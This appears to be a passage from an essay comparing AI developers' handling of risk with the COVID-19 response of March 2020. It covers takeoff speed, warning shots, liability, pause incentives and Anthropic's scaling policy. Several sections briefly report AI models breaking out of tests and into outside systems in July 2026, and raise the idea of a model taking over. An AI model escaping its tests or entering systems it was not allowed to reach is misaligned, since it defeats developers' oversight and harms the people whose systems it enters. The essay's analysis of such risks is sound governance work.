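Insurers have begun to limit their coverage of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions.

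An insurance exclusion leaves companies free to use AI but makes them bear the excluded losses, which gives careful companies a reason to limit risky uses. A less careful company may discover the gap in coverage only after something goes wrong, as the organizer of South by Southwest did with its insurance in 2020.

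## Whether the pattern of March 2020 would hold for AI

The organizations that acted early in March 2020 had already seen the virus spread through Wuhan and northern Italy. AI developers will get comparable warnings only if dangerous systems arrive gradually. In a gradual takeoff, also called a slow takeoff, AI becomes very powerful over years, and people can see weaker systems fail along the way. In a fast takeoff, the change takes weeks or less, which leaves companies and governments little time to respond.

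The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined slow takeoff in economic terms. World output would double over some period of four years before it first doubled within a single year. "Slow" is relative here, since doubling in four years takes yearly growth of

$$2^{1/4}-1\approx 19\%,$$

about six times the recent rate of around 3%.

### The pandemic as a trial run

People who expect gradual AI takeoff to be safer hope that institutions will learn from early systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem. Victoria Krakovna argued in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) that COVID-19 gave institutions all of these chances and that most wasted them. Governments had dealt with SARS, but did not apply its lessons to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month to stock up on protective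 equipment and build testing capacity, but most did neither. In March, many people were still calling the virus "just like the flu."

Masks were cheap and experts had warned of such an outbreak for years, so Krakovna took the failure to prepare as a bad sign for AI, where the danger is harder to picture. She thought a gradual AI takeoff might not be much safer than a sudden one unless institutions improved.

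Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that most institutions had acted within about two months, between mid-January and mid-March. That was too slow for the virus, but a gradual AI takeoff would allow years. This argument is strong if institutions can act on AI within two months. At a doubling time of three days, 60 days of unchecked growth multiply infections about a millionfold ($2^{20}$). If the danger from AI doubled every six months, the same delay would increase it by only about 26%. But the EU took about three years to negotiate its AI Act, and at that rate of doubling, the danger would grow 64-fold in three years. Shah also acknowledged that a slower threat might never produce the sense of crisis that made people decide quickly in 2020.

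Shah's other main argument was that AI safety depends on learning from the failures of weak systems before strong ones exist, so the fair comparison is with what governments did about pandemics before COVID-19. Krakovna partly agreed, considering that the better guide if AI takeoff lasted years, but the response during 2020 the better one if it lasted months. The mask shortage counts against governments in both comparisons.

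At first Shah also thought that the response to COVID-19 had gone badly because the pandemic posed so many new problems. A commenter, Raemon, answered that the worst failures were familiar, such as regulators who hampered testing and officials who waited three weeks to order lockdowns when simple arithmetic already showed they were needed. Shah conceded the point.

Raemon thought that in reasonably good outcomes, technology companies full of specialists would make most of the decisions about AI, and the failures would come from those companies' internal politics. Raemon also thought the military might try to take over. About two years before the decisive change, Raemon expected several companies to have similar technology. Some would be suitably cautious, as New Zealand and Singapore were with the virus, and others would be unable to make themselves slow down.

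New Zealand could protect its residents by closing its border, whatever other countries did. A cautious AI developer can't isolate itself this way, because a rival's model can harm the developer's staff and customers as easily as anyone else.

Another commenter thought the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff than a slow one, since the virus appeared suddenly, whereas in a slow takeoff everyone would see AI doing useful work for years beforehand. Krakovna doubted that this familiarity would help much, because if every home had a robot, some people would take the risks more seriously, but others would say that theirs had never tried to take over the world.

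*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a later forum post, uses the whole pandemic to predict a middling response to AI, with little chance of either a ban or the worst outcome. A reply rightly objected that a middling response might still end in disaster, since how well people respond is a separate question from how hard the problem is. Krakovna later noted that governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, so they may improve with practice, at least on threats similar to those they have already faced.

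### Would a warning shot change much?

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that a warning shot, an incident that does limited damage but reveals a larger danger, might change little. His test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous or more contagious in order to study them. By his account, campaigners for restrictions on this research had achieved "approximately nothing" after the pandemic. Their task should have been far easier than restraining AI, because governments often fund the research and few people defend it, while AI has enormous commercial backing.

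In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous research of this kind. So the warning did lead to action, but it took five years, and there was no large industry to resist it.

Several people replied that governments can fail at one task and still succeed at a harder one, citing the Y2K computer bug, the American program to secure Soviet nuclear weapons, and the tracking of asteroids. One recalled a researcher's conclusion that things are easy to ban if nobody really wants them. That fits chemical weapons, which had lost much of their military value, but it is discouraging for AI, which many people want.

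In another reply, a commenter suggested in passing that a warning shot might persuade the leading developers to work harder on safety or agree to slow their releases, even if no law changed. The commenter guessed that this might gain a couple of years. Developers responded within days to the break-ins of July 2026, but mostly by repairing their tests, which is a much smaller change.

The break-ins did change how some individuals felt about AI risk. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum post, is by someone who had read about AI risk for years and found some of the arguments convincing, but who did not feel that the danger was real until the incident at Hugging Face. A reader of AI safety forums is hardly typical of the public, but the NBA also stopped playing only after one of its own players tested positive.

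### The argument that companies should lead

In a 2018 talk, the governance researcher Jade Leung argued that AI companies were better placed than states to lead on AI governance, at least at the start. In her view, governments lack technical expertise, write rules that treat technology as fixed, and have authority only within their own countries. Developers are the first to see where the technology is going, and they already operate worldwide.

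Leung thought companies would act well out of self-interest, because clumsy regulation is expensive, customers and employees can leave, and firms "rely on the world existing." There was a precedent in biotechnology, where companies that make DNA to order began checking their customers' orders for signs of malicious use. A couple of years later, the practice became American policy.

Leung acknowledges that companies cannot pass laws, that outsiders are needed to check whether companies keep their promises, and that some companies care little about safety and "can get away with it." When a questioner pointed out that AI companies are not democratic, Leung admitted to having no solution for cases where they decide badly. A commenter on the transcript objected that good regulation need not freeze technology, since a regulator can set broad goals and leave the details to industry experts, or make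 senior executives legally responsible for the results.

Governments can also fail to act because the companies hold the information they need. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), says private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. The companies also have commercial reasons to resist costly rules and keep information about their systems secret. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million for its first two years, which the paper says is less than the major developers spend in a week.

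Wilkinson and colleagues think it may take a crisis for countries to agree on binding rules, and they treat COVID-19 as the example to avoid. Governments blamed one another, the virus's origin was in dispute, and WHO had no power to enforce anything. In the 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, central banks already had the authority and expertise to act. The paper therefore recommends setting up emergency channels between AI developers and governments before a crisis. Seattle's employers could organize a daily call within days partly because Challenge Seattle already existed for other purposes.

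### "Think back to February 2020"

The comparison became popular again as AI improved. In *An Inconvenient Truth*, a personal essay, Congdon (2025) wrote that his unease about AI reminded him of the weeks before March 2020, when people whose judgment he respected were alarmed and most of the media were not. He still thought skepticism was reasonable, because going from ChatGPT to a catastrophe is a large leap.

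Two months later, in *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) told readers to "think back to February 2020" and warned that AI would be much bigger than COVID-19. Shumer, who runs an AI company, was writing mainly about jobs, and advised readers to pay for the best models and practice with them for an hour a day. People who follow this advice increase their exposure to AI, whereas those who acted early in 2020 reduced their exposure to the virus.

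Several critics disputed the analogy. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, called Shumer's essay irresponsible. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, pointed out that the virus did not depend on human institutions to spread, while AI has to pass through markets, regulation, liability rules and slow purchasing departments. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, expected bottlenecks and time to adjust. Anyone could catch the virus, but a surgeon or a teacher would feel the effects of AI later than a programmer.

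These are good objections to the claim that AI will transform most people's work within weeks. They apply less to the risks that developers worry about most. A model could break into outside systems during a test, or speed up its own developer's research, before any other organization has bought it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew the same parallel at an event in April 2026. In OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026), Altman recalls that the company's researchers became obsessed with the virus in early 2020 and planned to work from home, and that a journalist mocked them. One cold night Altman walked through San Francisco in a mask, looking into crowded bars. Altman said the present felt the same because the models had already changed and society had not yet noticed. But in 2026 OpenAI's staff were building the systems they were warning about, whereas in 2020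 they could protect themselves by going home.

### What developers have that the early movers lacked

Developers are much better informed about AI than the exhibitors who left Barcelona were about the virus. They run the tests, keep the records and often see a failure months before the public does. But this early knowledge only helps others if the company discloses it. GovAI explains that Anthropic's older policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Sports leagues could not have postponed the consequences of a positive virus test by redefining what counted as positive.

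Authority in AI is also concentrated. Shumer writes that a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies are shaping the future of AI, and Leung thought the small number of important developers made them easier to influence. A few executives could change course quickly, but they could also choose to carry on, as the heads of Costco and Tesla did in 2020.

AI researchers are hard to replace, which gives them some of the leverage that NBA players had. But staff pressure works on one employer at a time, and a competitor may do what that employer refuses to do. In 2018, Google engineers wrote an open letter objecting to selling AI to the government. A questioner at Leung's talk noted that Google then said it would not, while Microsoft said it would. The NBA had no rival league that could have quickly taken over its games if players had refused to play.

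### When most of the harm falls on others

Employers that closed their offices in March 2020 were protecting their staff from a danger that came from outside. An AI developer produces the hazard, so it is more like the cruise lines or the Cheltenham Festival, which spread the virus through their own business and kept operating for as long as they could.

In the earlier example of external harm, a person who bore 30 of the 80 units of harm chose an activity level $a$ of 0.7. Suppose that a developer faces the same choice but bears only 1 of the 80. It increases its activity until

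$$100(1-a)=1,\quad\text{so}\quad a=0.99.$$

The best level for everyone is still 0.2.

| Activity | Value to the developer | Own harm | Harm to others | Net result for the developer | Net result for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 79 | 49 | −30 |
| 0.99 | 50.0 | 1.0 | 78.2 | 49.0 | −29.2 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 0.2 | 15.8 | 17.8 | 2 |

Self-interested caution achieved about 60% of the possible improvement when the person bore 30 units, but here it achieves about 2.5%. The developer can understand the danger perfectly and still hardly slow down. The numbers are invented, and they leave out the benefits of AI to customers. Including them would raise the best level. The numbers also leave out concern for other people, which many AI researchers plainly have.

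Liability could make developers bear more of the harm. Each additional unit of harm a developer bears lowers the level it chooses by 0.01, so a developer that expected lawsuits to cost it 30 more units would choose 0.69. Liability should also work better for AI than it did for the virus, because developers keep records of what their models do. But liability fails for the largest disasters, because a company worth $1 trillion that causes $50 trillion of damage can pay for at most 2% of it, or 1.6 of the 80 units.

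Reputation has a similar effect when outsiders can see what a company is doing. GovAI argues that Anthropic's old promise to pause discouraged it from releasing a model without adequate safeguards, because critics and perhaps regulators would have responded. Under the new policy, Anthropic could publish a report concluding that the risk is unacceptably high and still go ahead, and GovAI expects the reaction to be weaker. Customers are also unlikely to punish a company for a dangerous model that it uses only internally and that they have never heard of.

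### Why a pause can reward rivals

Leung's remark that firms depend on the world existing suggests another reply. If AI killed everyone, its developers would die too, and if it ruined the economy, they would not get rich. Whether this fear would make one company stop depends on how much its leaders think their own work adds to the danger.

Take two equal developers. If both continue, each earns 6. If both pause, each earns 5. If only one pauses, it earns nothing and its rival earns 10. Each company that continues also adds a risk of catastrophe that costs both of them 2. The first developer's results are then:

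| | Rival continues | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer continues | 6 − 4 = 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Developer pauses | 0 − 2 = −2 | 5 |

Continuing is better for the developer whatever its rival does, yet both would prefer a joint pause, with a payoff of 5 each, to a race, with a payoff of 2 each. If the risk added by each company's work reduced both companies' payoffs by 7 instead of 2, pausing would be better for each whatever the other did. A developer can therefore stop without any agreement because it is exposed to catastrophe itself, but only if its leaders believe that their own research, and not just AI research in general, is very dangerous.

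Some believe that a developer pausing alone would increase the danger. Anthropic argues in its policy that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes a similar objection by the blogger Scott Alexander, that pressure to slow down will mostly discourage the friendliest companies and let reckless ones build advanced AI first. The argument suits any company that would rather continue, but it may still be correct. It is weaker for a developer far enough ahead to pause for a while without losing its lead.

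It also assumes that rivals would ignore the pause. GovAI thinks a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have spurred others to act. When the NBA stopped, the other leagues followed instead of keeping the television audience for themselves. But they could not expect a permanent advantage from playing on, while AI developers may well expect one.

The most direct answer is for rival companies to agree to act together. Anthropic has promised to follow its stricter recommendations for the whole industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without regulators. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026, Altman paused training, according to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman*.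 The newsletter describes slowing a whole industry as harder, because it could look like collusion.

When Seattle's employers agreed to send staff home together, they were not limiting what they sold, but AI companies that agree to delay better products may be breaking competition law. A government could permit such an agreement, but it would also have to enforce it. A participant in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum discussion of Anthropic's new policy, quoted an earlier warning that voluntary commitments, and even regulation, could be too hard to enforce on everyone. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models' weights, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its own industry by treaty. An agreement among American companies would be easier to reach, but each would still worry about Chinese developers.

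### No positive test and no end date

Everyone in the NBA understood Rudy Gobert's positive test in the same way. AI developers have no comparable test for whether a model has become too dangerous. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz lists among the policy's disappointments its failure to create consensus about how risky particular models were, especially in biology.

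Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is hard to apply. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and better methods make it three times as effective, a ninefold gain in total. Doubling the rate of progress, which is the threshold, would then mean a gain of $9\times 9=81$ times in one year. To apply the threshold, the company has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Executives who want to continue can nearly always find a reasonable estimate that shows the threshold hasn't been reached.

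Some AI warnings are much clearer, such as when a model has entered a real company's systems. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it began looking for such cases. Clear incidents will probably keep producing quick responses. But they point to a specific fault, so the natural response is to repair that fault, as a hotel might clean one room after a guest fell ill.

In March 2020 most organizations expected to stop for only a few weeks, which made the decision easier. An AI developer that stopped until it could show that more powerful models were safe could not tell its investors when it would resume. GovAI reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of Anthropic's new policy, thinks the highest standards of security against theft are currently impossible to meet. A developer that promised to pause until it met them would not know how long the pause would last.

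A developer could instead pause for a fixed period, such as three months, to carry out particular tests, and then decide again. It would lose much less than in an open-ended pause, and rivals could copy it more easily, but the pause would help only if three months were enough to learn something useful.

### Companies that use AI

Businesses that buy AI from a developer resemble the employers of 2020 much more closely than the developer does. If a model leaks a bank's data or damages its systems, the bank suffers much of the harm. It can ban the tool and allow it again a month later, and its competitors gain little in the meantime. If the bank bore 50 of the 80 units of harm in the example, it would choose an activity level of 0.5, far below the developer's 0.99.

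Wilkinson and colleagues describe a similar case from 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware locked computers around the world. Some English hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. But Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw WannaCry exploited two months before the attack, and many organizations, including parts of the health service, had not installed it. They responded quickly once the attack was visible, but had not taken a simple precaution when it was only likely.

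Switching AI off will become harder as companies rely on it more. Offices could close in 2020 because their staff already had laptops and video calls. A company that uses AI for most of its programming may have no comparable substitute. Shumer's advice to adopt AI early would make switching it off later even harder if enough firms followed it.

Customers could also put pressure on developers. Mobile World Congress collapsed when exhibitors withdrew, because they were most of what it had to offer. Similarly, a developer that lost several of its largest customers over a safety failure would have to respond. Customers would have much less influence over models the developer never sells, including those it uses for its own research.
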